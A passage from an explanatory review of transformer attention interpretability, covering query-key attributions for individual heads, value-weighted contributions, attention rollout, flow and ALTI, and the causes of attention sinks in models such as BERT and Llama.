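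An attribution explains one attention score on one input, so a rule inferred from it needs to be tested on other inputs. In individual examples with years, a key feature for "1" interacted with a query feature for the three digits that followed, which fits a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and tested each year, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986. Neither the heatmaps nor the attributions had shown this limit, which the researchers do not explain, and testing only 1776 and 1945 would have missed it.

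Heads with several behaviours appear to be common. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second", found one that also completes acronyms and copies earlier tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most strongly associated with each head in the smallest GPT-2. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. That figure is rough because a person judged whether the features were related and may have missed patterns shared by features that look unrelated. For one head, the study confirmed the result without using features. It deleted the output of each head in the same layer in turn, on two different tasks, and that head mattered most for both.

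### A head that selects answers

Anthropic's earlier work described how the answer-selection head handles multiple-choice questions. A query feature for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" interacts with a key feature for "correct answer", and the head copies that answer's label. But when Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which the head was most active, they found no multiple-choice questions. Such questions are a small part of ordinary text, so it would be odd if a whole head handled only them.

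The weights alone gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which the researchers say is typical of middle layers. Principal component analysis produced a single cloud with no clusters. The attributions were more informative. In both a piece of sentiment-classification code and a dialogue between two speakers, when the model was about to produce matching content, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant. The value-output computation always copied that content.

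This could be one general behaviour or many specific ones with the same form. The features don't immediately show which, because a different set is active in each case, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurs with the sentiment key feature. So the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that pointed in nearly the same direction after the same multiplication. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the head's key matrix aligns them. The same was true on the query side. For the years behaviour of the three-behaviour head, the nearest features were all about years.

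Their best guess is that this head does one thing, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "content marked as relevant" is too loose a description to check against every text. More examples seem to fit a loose description, so the agreement they found is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be for the years. There may also be no short description. A rule about the token "1" needs only one direction in the key, while a rule about everything that a context can make relevant may need many, and researchers have little experience interpreting such objects.

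### A head that attends to the item that does not belong

The last of the four heads mostly connects places, but also some people and sports teams. The first examples contradicted the obvious guess that it links things that belong together. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a sentence Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

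A further test used 185 generated sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", each with four cities in the country and one outside it. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The head's matrices show how this happens. The researchers computed a query for each country from "The country X" and a key for each city from "The city X is well known". They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then measured the cosine similarity between queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

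| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of foreign cities | +0.01 |

The residual stream represents a country and its cities as somewhat alike, and the head's matrices reverse the sign of that similarity, which lowers the home cities' scores. The foreign city gets its weight because the other cities score low and the softmax weights must sum to 1, not because the query matches it especially well. Luger and colleagues call this mechanism same-set suppression. If each of the four home cities scores 2 points less than the foreign one, and no other token gets any weight, the foreign city gets 0.65 of the weight.

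The results were less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in a single region with no odd one out. The researchers conclude that they have identified part of what the head does with places but cannot separate it cleanly from the rest.

### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The largest query-key attribution for this seemingly random link paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a".

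If the head was responding to a mismatch between countries, removing the mismatch should lower the weight. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10. But the median weight with the 51 other African countries was 0.27, so most of the fall does not depend on Zambia. A weight of 0.87 corresponds to odds of about 6.7 to 1. A typical other country divides those odds by about 18, and Zambia divides them by about 77, so matching the countries accounts for the remaining factor of roughly four. This effect is sizeable and in the predicted direction, but it is far smaller than the drop from 0.87 to 0.08 suggests, and something else about "Ivory Coast" in that sentence must have raised the weight.

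Luger and colleagues then looked for the source of the Zambian feature at the word "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so they ranked the model's heads by their attention weight from "a" to "chikumbuso". One of these heads, in an earlier layer, had an output at "a" that contained exactly the Zambian features that the later head's keys respond to. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, in which one head writes to a position and a later head uses what it wrote as part of the key. Their induction heads also depend on it. Deleting the earlier head's output at "a" and checking whether the later head's weight on "a" fell would test the link directly.

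Nobody could have found this explanation by looking at the heatmap alone, because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) studies such links between heads more generally. It gives methods for identifying the features that a model writes at a token and that later cause heads to attend to that token.

### Whether a head is the right thing to describe

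All of this assumes that a head is a sensible unit. A head with three behaviours might be better described as three units, and one behaviour may be spread over several heads, none of which makes much sense alone. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers with a larger number of simpler learned units and found that about 25% of these units drew on more than one of the original heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the parameters of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, of which only a few should matter for any one input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, even for a behaviour as basic as attending to the previous token.

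Luger and colleagues nevertheless say that they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model. Their standard is stricter, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are examined together. Two heads that each attend to the previous token would not meet it. The learned units also depend on the method that produced them, so a unit that spans two heads may reflect the method as well as the model. Attributions depend on the method too, because they can only include features that the dictionary contains. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interacting features without a trained dictionary. Agreement between its results and those of a dictionary-based method would be better evidence than either gives alone.

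Attributions for single pairs of positions would also miss one kind of behaviour. A head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A higher scores. Examining the score on B alone would not reveal that rule. Luger and colleagues have so far studied only one pair at a time, and don't know how often heads work this way.

### From routing to the answer

Query-key attributions explain why a head put weight on a position, so they support claims about routing. Even a complete attribution does not show that the model's prediction depended on that weight. The tests on the country sentences, the years and the word "a" measured only attention weights, not whether the model would have continued the text differently.

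Kamath and colleagues also identified which heads carried information between features. For each connection between a feature at one position and a feature at another position in the next layer, they used the value-output attributions described above to calculate how much of the connection passed through each head. They then changed features and observed the effect on the model's answer.

One prompt asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries only. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second group more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. This shows what the head can do when amplified,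 but not that the answer normally depends on it.

The model normally continues another prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", with "Sally". The attributions pointed to a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the earlier "Sally". When the researchers removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the prediction depended on where the heads attended, because the change altered only the attention scores and not the information being copied. But the researchers had to change between 3 and 10% of all the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers begin to attend in its place. When they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes. An attribution can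 therefore be right about why a head attended to "Sally" even if switching off that head alone would not change the answer.

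## How much an attended position adds to the output

Anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly what the position "Paris" added to a head's output, using the attention weight on that position and the vector it multiplies. Knowing why the head attended to "Paris" is not enough to determine this contribution.

### Weight times value

Let uⱼ = W_O W_V xⱼ be the transformed value of position j, which is the vector the head would output if it put all its weight on that position. The head's output hᵢ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight aᵢⱼ, so position j adds a vector of length aᵢⱼ|uⱼ|.

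Suppose the transformed values of "Paris", "is" and "in" all point in the same direction and have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Product | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.84 | 0.1 | 0.084 | 24% |
| is | 0.11 | 2 | 0.228 | 64% |
| in | 0.04 | 1 | 0.042 | 12% |

The first position holds 84% of the attention weight but supplies about 24% of the output. Most of the output comes from "is", which would look pale on a heatmap because its weight is low.

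Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found many tokens in GPT-2 with small attention weights and very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the output as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

The reverse case, a large weight on a short vector, allows a head to write almost nothing. The output can never be longer than the weighted sum of the lengths:

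|hᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ|uⱼ|

The head in the example would write a vector of length 0.1 if it put all its weight on "Paris", and one of length 2 if it put all its weight on "is". *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses the same bound to argue that attending mainly to short vectors leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged.

### The no-op hypothesis for BERT's separator token

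This possibility first came up as a guess about BERT. Its input contains special tokens that don't represent words, including one at the start and a separator at the end of each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention weights of every head on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each with two separators. The separators would get about 1/64 of the total if the weights were equal, but in layers 6 to 10 they got more than half.

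Clark and colleagues speculated that weight on a separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. They based this on heads with a recognisable function, such as one in layer 8 that attends from the direct object of a verb to the verb and picks the right word 87% of the time. When the query is at a word that is not a noun, this head mostly attends to a separator. Another explanation is that separators collect a summary of their passage for other positions to read. If so, a head should spread its weight over the passage when the query is at a separator, but more than 90% of the weight from separators went to separators.

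Clark and colleagues computed how strongly BERT's training loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where the weights on separators become large, the loss responded very little to changes in those weights. A short uⱼ could explain this, because raising aᵢⱼ slightly, with the other weights fixed, changes the head's output by that amount times uⱼ. A long uⱼ would also produce a weak response if it pointed in a direction that has little effect on later layers.

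Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues made the missing measurement in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They were also the first to state fully that a weight is only one of two factors in a contribution. They ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' data and compared each weight, aᵢⱼ, with the size of the contribution, aᵢⱼ|uⱼ|. Separators, the start token and punctuation had large weights but generally made small contributions. They also calculated the rank correlation between weight and vector length, which is 1 when the two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other.

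| Kind of token | Rank correlation between weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For separators, the largest weights tend to fall on the shortest vectors, so weight and length partly cancel. This is good evidence that separators add little to the heads' outputs. It supports the no-op reading more directly than the gradients do, but it doesn't show how separators affect BERT's predictions.

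The same measurements suggest that heatmaps are more reliable for ordinary words. Within a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was only 22% of their mean, so among ordinary words a much larger weight will usually mean a larger contribution. Rare words are a systematic exception. They had longer vectors than common words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while the weights showed almost no relation to rarity (0.06). A heatmap of BERT therefore tends to understate the contribution of rare words.

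### Testing contributions on word alignment

Kobayashi and colleagues also returned to translation, where reference alignments show which words correspond. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. The decoder, the half of the network that generates the translation, takes the last English word it produced as input and predicts the next one. Early layers tended to attend to the German counterpart of the input word, and late layers to that of the next word, so the researchers scored pairings for both English words. Lower error rates mean closer agreement with the reference.

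| English word paired | Layers | Error by weight | Error by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word just read | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word about to come | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word about to come | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Contributions did better than attention weights throughout. The best layer had an alignment error rate of 25.0, between those of two standard alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). Much of the improvement came from the token that marks the end of the German sentence, which often received a high attention weight but had a short vector.

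Finding the best layer normally requires the reference alignments. For the word just read, they were unnecessary because the layer with the largest average contribution was also the best one. For the word about to come, the layer selected this way had an error rate of 83.0, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The reference alignments record which words people consider translations of each other, so agreement with them makes the contributions more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but does not show that the network's choice of word depended on those contributions.

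### Direction and cancellation

A vector's length reliably measures its contribution only when the vectors point in roughly the same direction. If "Paris" in the example pointed opposite to the other two, the lengths would stay the same, but the output would shrink from 0.35 to 0.19 because "Paris" would cancel part of what the others add.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes this into account:

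cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (|uⱼ| / |hᵢ|) × cos(hᵢ, uⱼ)

The last factor is the cosine similarity between the transformed value and the output. Like attention weights, the contributions add up to 1, but they can be negative. With "Paris" reversed, the rounded contributions are −0.45 for "Paris", 1.23 for "is" and 0.23 for "in". A second version compares each vector with the summed output of all the heads in the layer, so a head whose output is very small gets small contributions at every position.

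In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, direction mattered more than length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how much of the variation in this second measure they could explain using only some of its factors. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45%. Multiplying the weights by length raised this to 58%, while multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. For the first token, which is usually an attention sink in this model, the weight alone explained only 8%.

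They then tested whether the measure identifies tokens that matter to the model's predictions. In four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by various measures, set the transformed values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero at every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. The absolute size of the contribution gave the best ranking at every removal rate, and raw attention weights gave the worst. The main comparison left attention sinks in place, because removing them harms predictions disproportionately. The test also favours measures built from transformed values, because those are the values set to zero. However, measures based on length also use transformed values, and adding direction brought the largest improvement.

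A single number can't fully describe a vector's role in a sum. If one position adds one unit of a feature and the other positions together subtract one unit, the output contains none of that feature, and the first position's measured contribution may be zero. Without that position, though, the output would contain negative one unit of the feature. A contribution that is a small part of the output may also be the part that a later layer uses.

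### The rest of the layer

A head's output is only part of the new vector, because the layer adds it to the residual stream. BERT then rescales the sum by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the earlier analysis to these steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. One can divide each term separately by the standard deviation of the whole sum, so the result still splits exactly into one vector per position.

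The researchers used these vectors to calculate how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. They divided the length of the other positions' combined contribution by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own contribution.

| What is counted in BERT-base | Average share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Contributions to the heads' outputs | 85.2% |
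| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual stream | 48.6% |
| Contributions, including the residual stream | 22.3% |
| Contributions, including the residual stream and rescaling | 18.8% |

By the final figure, other words contribute under a fifth of the new vector on average, whereas the heatmaps suggest they contribute almost all of it. The share ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%, and it is relatively higher at positions where the input hides a word that BERT must guess. BERT makes its predictions at those positions, so the low average doesn't mean that context hardly matters. The figures also depend on the model's design and size. The smallest BERT mixed in 37% and a larger version 15%, and many newer models rescale a vector before the heads read it instead of after.

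Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward layer, which can amplify or erase what attention has added. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) covers the whole transformer layer with a method called Value Zeroing. The method sets one position's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output vectors change, so it doesn't need to split a non-linear computation into a sum.

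### What a position holds in a deep layer

All these measures trace an output back to positions in the layer below. After the first layer, those positions also contain information from other words, as the Zambian feature on the word "a" showed, so tracing the output back to the input takes a further step.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offered two ways to trace weights back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow. Both start from one grid of weights per layer, normally the average over its heads. Both also have to account for the residual stream. If the weights in a layer form a matrix A, the methods replace it with

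Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was. Half of each new vector then comes from attention and half from the old vector at the same position.

Take two layers over "Paris is in". In the first, "is" gives 0.8 to "Paris" and 0.2 to itself, and "in" gives 0.2 to "Paris", 0.2 to "is" and 0.6 to itself. "Paris" can attend only to itself. In the second layer, "in" gives 0.8 to "is" and 0.2 to itself, with nothing for "Paris". Adding the residual stream changes the rows to these:

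| Layer and query | Paris | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "is" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "in" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, "in" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

*Attention rollout* treats each number as the proportion of a vector that comes from the position below. To find how much of "Paris" reaches "in" after two layers, one multiplies the numbers along each path between them and adds the products. The path through "is" gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the path that reaches "in" in the first layer and stays there gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, for a total of 0.22. Doing this for all pairs of positions is the same as multiplying the two layers' matrices, Â₂Â₁. The discussion of position bias used the same calculation to get the cumulative shares for heads that spread their weight equally.

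*Attention flow* treats each number as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from "in" at the top to a given token at the bottom. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the path through "is" carries 0.4 and the other path carries 0.1, for a total of 0.5 for "Paris". Adding the paths works here because they share no pipes. In a deeper network, paths do share pipes, and adding them would count some capacity twice, so the method needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

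| Token | Raw weight from "in", layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| in | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Both methods recover a contribution from "Paris" that the second layer's heatmap doesn't show. The rollout values sum to 1, but the flow values don't, because each is a separate maximum. The flow values also distinguish less sharply between tokens. Flow is much slower too. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

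### What rollout and flow leave out

Neither method uses the transformed values. Adding I to A and multiplying the results assumes that heads copy vectors unchanged, so that every uⱼ equals xⱼ. A separator with a large attention weight is therefore given its full weight even when its transformed vector is tiny, and this error carries into every later layer. Both methods also leave out the feed-forward layers, and averaging the heads ignores that some copy a lot and others almost nothing.

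The equal split between attention and residual stream is also an assumption, and the measurements in BERT contradict it. If each layer in the example kept 80% of the old vector instead of half, the rollout value for "Paris" would fall from 0.22 to 0.06. In their work on position bias, Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the split in each layer of the model instead of assuming it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this ranking, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, raw weights did better, at 0.69 compared with 0.32 for rollout and flow.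 That makes sense because little mixing has happened by then, and the fixed residual share only blurs the weights.

The advantage of rollout and flow over raw weights nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that classified film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared the last-layer values with gradients, which estimate the effect of small changes to the input. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They tested only models without a causal mask. In left-to-right models, which have one, both methods favour early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each query can see. Few published rollout maps of these models would be reliable without that correction.

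### Multiplying contributions through the layers

ALTI, a method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with better estimates of contribution. For each position, it takes the exact decomposition that includes the residual stream and rescaling, and measures the distance from each term to the complete output vector, which takes the term's direction into account. Closer terms get larger contributions, and a term gets none if its distance from the output is greater than the output's length. The method measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between entries, because a few entries in these models are extremely large and would dominate if the differences were squared.

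The researchers deleted the top-ranked words from a text, in steps of up to half its length, and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's original answer. A bigger fall suggests a more faithful ranking. For BERT on short film reviews and on longer reviews of businesses, the results were:

| Method | What it multiplies across layers | Film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights | 0.074 | 0.076 |
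| Globenc | Vector lengths | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| ALTI | Closeness to the output | 0.317 | 0.255 |

ALTI also beat the gradient methods in the comparison. Ferrando and colleagues then changed only the measure of contribution, from length to closeness, squaring the entries in both cases. Deleting words from film reviews caused a fall of 0.134 with length and 0.300 with closeness. This agrees with what Cunningham and Muça Cirone later found about direction in much larger models. However, deleting words produces odd texts, which may account for some of the fall.

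*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extended ALTI to translation models, where it tracks contributions from both the source sentence and the words already translated. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues used value-output attributions, which assign contributions to single features at a position rather than to the position's whole vector.

ALTI measures contributions to the last layer's vector and leaves out the classifier applied to it. It would therefore give the word "waste" in a review the same score for the negative label as for the positive one. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores for each head with gradients for a chosen label, so its maps can differ between labels. This label-specific information comes from the gradients, which are not part of the attention pattern.

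## Why heads put large weights on uninformative positions

Many heads in large language models put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, so a weight of 0.84 on "Paris" at the start of a text would most likely have nothing to do with cities. The first token is often only a marker for the beginning of the text. A position that gets large weights regardless of its content is called an attention sink, and BERT's separator tokens were an early example.

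Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the term "attention sink" to Xiao and colleagues, who used it in 2023 for tokens that attract much of a head's weight although they probably mean little. Vig and Belinkov had described the same pattern in 2019 as "null attention". Xiao and colleagues found that a language model reading a long text through a sliding window of recent tokens performs worse unless it also keeps the sink tokens.

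The running example suggests why losing an uninformative token could do so much harm. If the transformed value of "Paris" is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, only 0.11 times the vector from "is" plus 0.04 times the vector from "in". Without "Paris", those weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the head adds a vector about 6.4 times as long.

### Defining and measuring a sink

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink by attention weights alone. Position s is an ε-sink for a set of queries if every query in the set gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also requires that the token contribute little information. Under the first definition, whether a sink contributes little information has to be measured.

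To measure how strong a sink is, one averages the weights it receives. In a left-to-right model with T tokens, only the queries from position s onwards can see position s, so the average is

αₛ = (aₛₛ + … + a_Tₛ) / (T − s + 1)

If "Paris" gets a weight of 1 from itself, 0.9 from "is" and 0.84 from "in", its average weight is 0.91. In a 64-token text, a head that spread its weight equally over the visible positions would give the first token an average of only 0.07.

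In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The count tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models on texts of a fixed length. They tried ordinary text, random tokens, and a single repeated token.

| Model | Heads with a first-token sink: ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
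|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks appeared even in a model with 14 million parameters, and training a model to chat made little difference to them in most cases.

### How heads find the first token

The sinks still appear on random tokens, so they don't depend on what the text means. They can't depend on the first position alone either, because in three of the models they disappear when every token is the same. Those models use rotary embeddings, so position affects only the attention scores. If all the tokens are identical, all the values are too, and any weighted average of them is the same vector. Gu and colleagues proved that the vectors therefore stay identical across positions, so nothing distinguishes the first one. GPT-2 adds a different embedding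 at each position, which keeps the vectors distinct even when the tokens are identical.

On ordinary text, the early layers of Llama 3 8B make the first token's residual-stream vector far longer than the others. A few enormous entries account for most of its length. The rescaling step before each head removes the extra length but leaves those entries dominant, so the first token's key points in an unusual direction. The key is short, but it forms a small angle with most queries, so it scores high with nearly all of them. Gu and colleagues compare this to a bias, a constant that raises one position's score almost regardless of the query.

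This complicates the distinction between position and content. Reordering the words and rerunning the model leaves the sink in first place, so the head looks positional. If one moves the vectors instead, as Urrutia and colleagues did in their test, the high score should largely follow the long vector, and the same head would look symbolic. Both results would be correct, because the head responds to a property of the vector that earlier layers give to whichever token comes first.

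### The softmax constraint

The most common explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy. Putting most of the weight on a position with a high score and a very short value vector keeps the head's output small. If this is right, sinks should disappear when a head has another way to keep its output small, or when its weights no longer have to add up to 1.

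Gu and colleagues tested both predictions by training small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. In one version, they gave every head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. In others, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. The loss measures how badly a model predicts new text.

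| Attention in each head | Heads with a first-token sink | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key with a value of zero | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra value without a key | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | – | 3.74 |

The two sigmoid rows are the best evidence for the explanation, because the models differ only in whether the weights must add up to 1. (For the model without this constraint, Gu and colleagues divided the weights by their sum afterwards to apply the same threshold.) The result held in a model with a billion parameters, where switching from softmax to the sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% but slightly increased the loss. Gu and colleagues did not train larger models this way, and they claim only that the constraint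 is at least part of the cause.

They also varied the extra key's value and found that the key served as a sink only when it added little to the output. When the value was a fixed vector of length 20 along one coordinate instead of zero, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 25.9% again had one on the first token.

### Why the sink is usually the first token

The first token is a convenient place for unneeded weight because the causal mask lets every query attend to it. Its vector also contains nothing from the rest of the text, so early layers can easily make it distinctive.

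However, training can move the sink to another position. When Gu and colleagues put the same token second or third in every training text, the sink formed on that token. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14.1% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2.0% on the first. They also trained models in which each query could attend only to a window of recent tokens. Queries that could still attend to the start of the text used it as a sink, but later queries did not use the first token in their own window, so being the earliest token a query can attend to is not enough to make a token a sink.

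The causal mask isn't necessary for a sink either. Diffusion language models start with a text in which every word is masked and fill it in over several passes, and every position can attend to every other. *One Token Is Enough* examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found that the sinks moved from one position to another between passes, so the causal mask seems to determine where a sink stays. The value vectors at the sinks were much shorter than ordinary ones, with an average length of 2.4 compared with 7.6 in LLaDA, and 3.2 compared with 7.8 in Dream.

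A model can also come to depend on one particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a beginning-of-text marker always in first place, and 90.8% of the heads had a sink on it. When they left out the marker at test time, the share fell to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the probability given to the correct next token fell from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 1,900. In models trained without a fixed marker, the first token served as a sink whether or not it was a marker, and leaving the marker out hardly changed the loss. However, in a version where tokens could attend only within their own document, leaving it out cut the share of heads with a sink from 83.3% to 50.2%.

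### Sinks and the mixing of information

The softmax constraint doesn't explain why so many heads have no useful information to add. Barbero and colleagues argue that a deep model needs most of its heads to add little, because each attention layer mixes information between positions. If many layers mix strongly, the vectors at different positions become too similar to be useful.

They show that a sum of path products, like the one in attention rollout, limits how strongly a change in one token can affect another position's final vector. The bound treats the weights as fixed, although changing a token can also change them. If every head puts 0.8 of its weight on a sink, only 0.2 is left for the other positions. The product for a path that crosses twice between ordinary positions is then about 1/25 of what it would be without the sink. The number of paths grows with the length of the text and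 the depth of the model, so longer texts and larger models should produce stronger sinks.

The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more, although all reached a similar loss. To test the effect of model size, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1, using a stricter threshold of 0.8.

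| Llama 3.1 version | Number of heads | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| 70 billion | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| 405 billion | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Barbero and colleagues also changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much this affected other positions. The effect was much larger when they removed the beginning-of-text marker.

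The experiment on text length is the most convincing of the three because it varies only one thing at a time. The Llama models differ in more than size, and Gu and colleagues found stronger sinks in larger models in only one of the five families they examined. However, their lower threshold may have hidden differences between models in which nearly every head already had a sink. Gemma may rely on the marker, so part of the wider spread after its removal could come from the model no longer working properly.

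### A large weight that turns a head down

If a sink's transformed value is close to zero, the weight on it determines how much the head writes. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, rewrite the head's output as

hᵢ ≈ (1 − aᵢₛ) Σ ãᵢⱼ uⱼ

where aᵢₛ is the weight on the sink, the sum covers all the other positions, uⱼ is a position's transformed value, and ãᵢⱼ is the weight it would have if the sink were absent. In the example, the head would combine "is" and "in" in the proportions 0.73 and 0.27 and then multiply the result by 0.16. The brightest cell on the heatmap would show how far the head is turned down.

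The length of the value vector can change from one token to the next. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. In their sample, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers need sinks for tasks like this, where a model should act only when a trigger is present.

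### Two computations with the same heatmap

A sink with a longer value vector lets the head broadcast that vector across the text or image, because the many queries that put nearly all their weight on the sink receive nearly the same vector from it. On a heatmap, a do-nothing sink and a broadcast sink both appear as a bright vertical stripe.

Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong do-nothing sink must have a short value:

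‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

Here v is the sink's value, measured after the output matrix W_O, ‖v‖ is its length, and V is the length of the longest value at any position. Each query in question puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on the sink, and the head's output for that query has a length of at most δ. The other positions share a weight of at most ε, so together they add a vector no longer than εV. The sink's contribution equals the output minus that vector, so its length is at most δ + εV. Its length is also at least (1 − ε)‖v‖.

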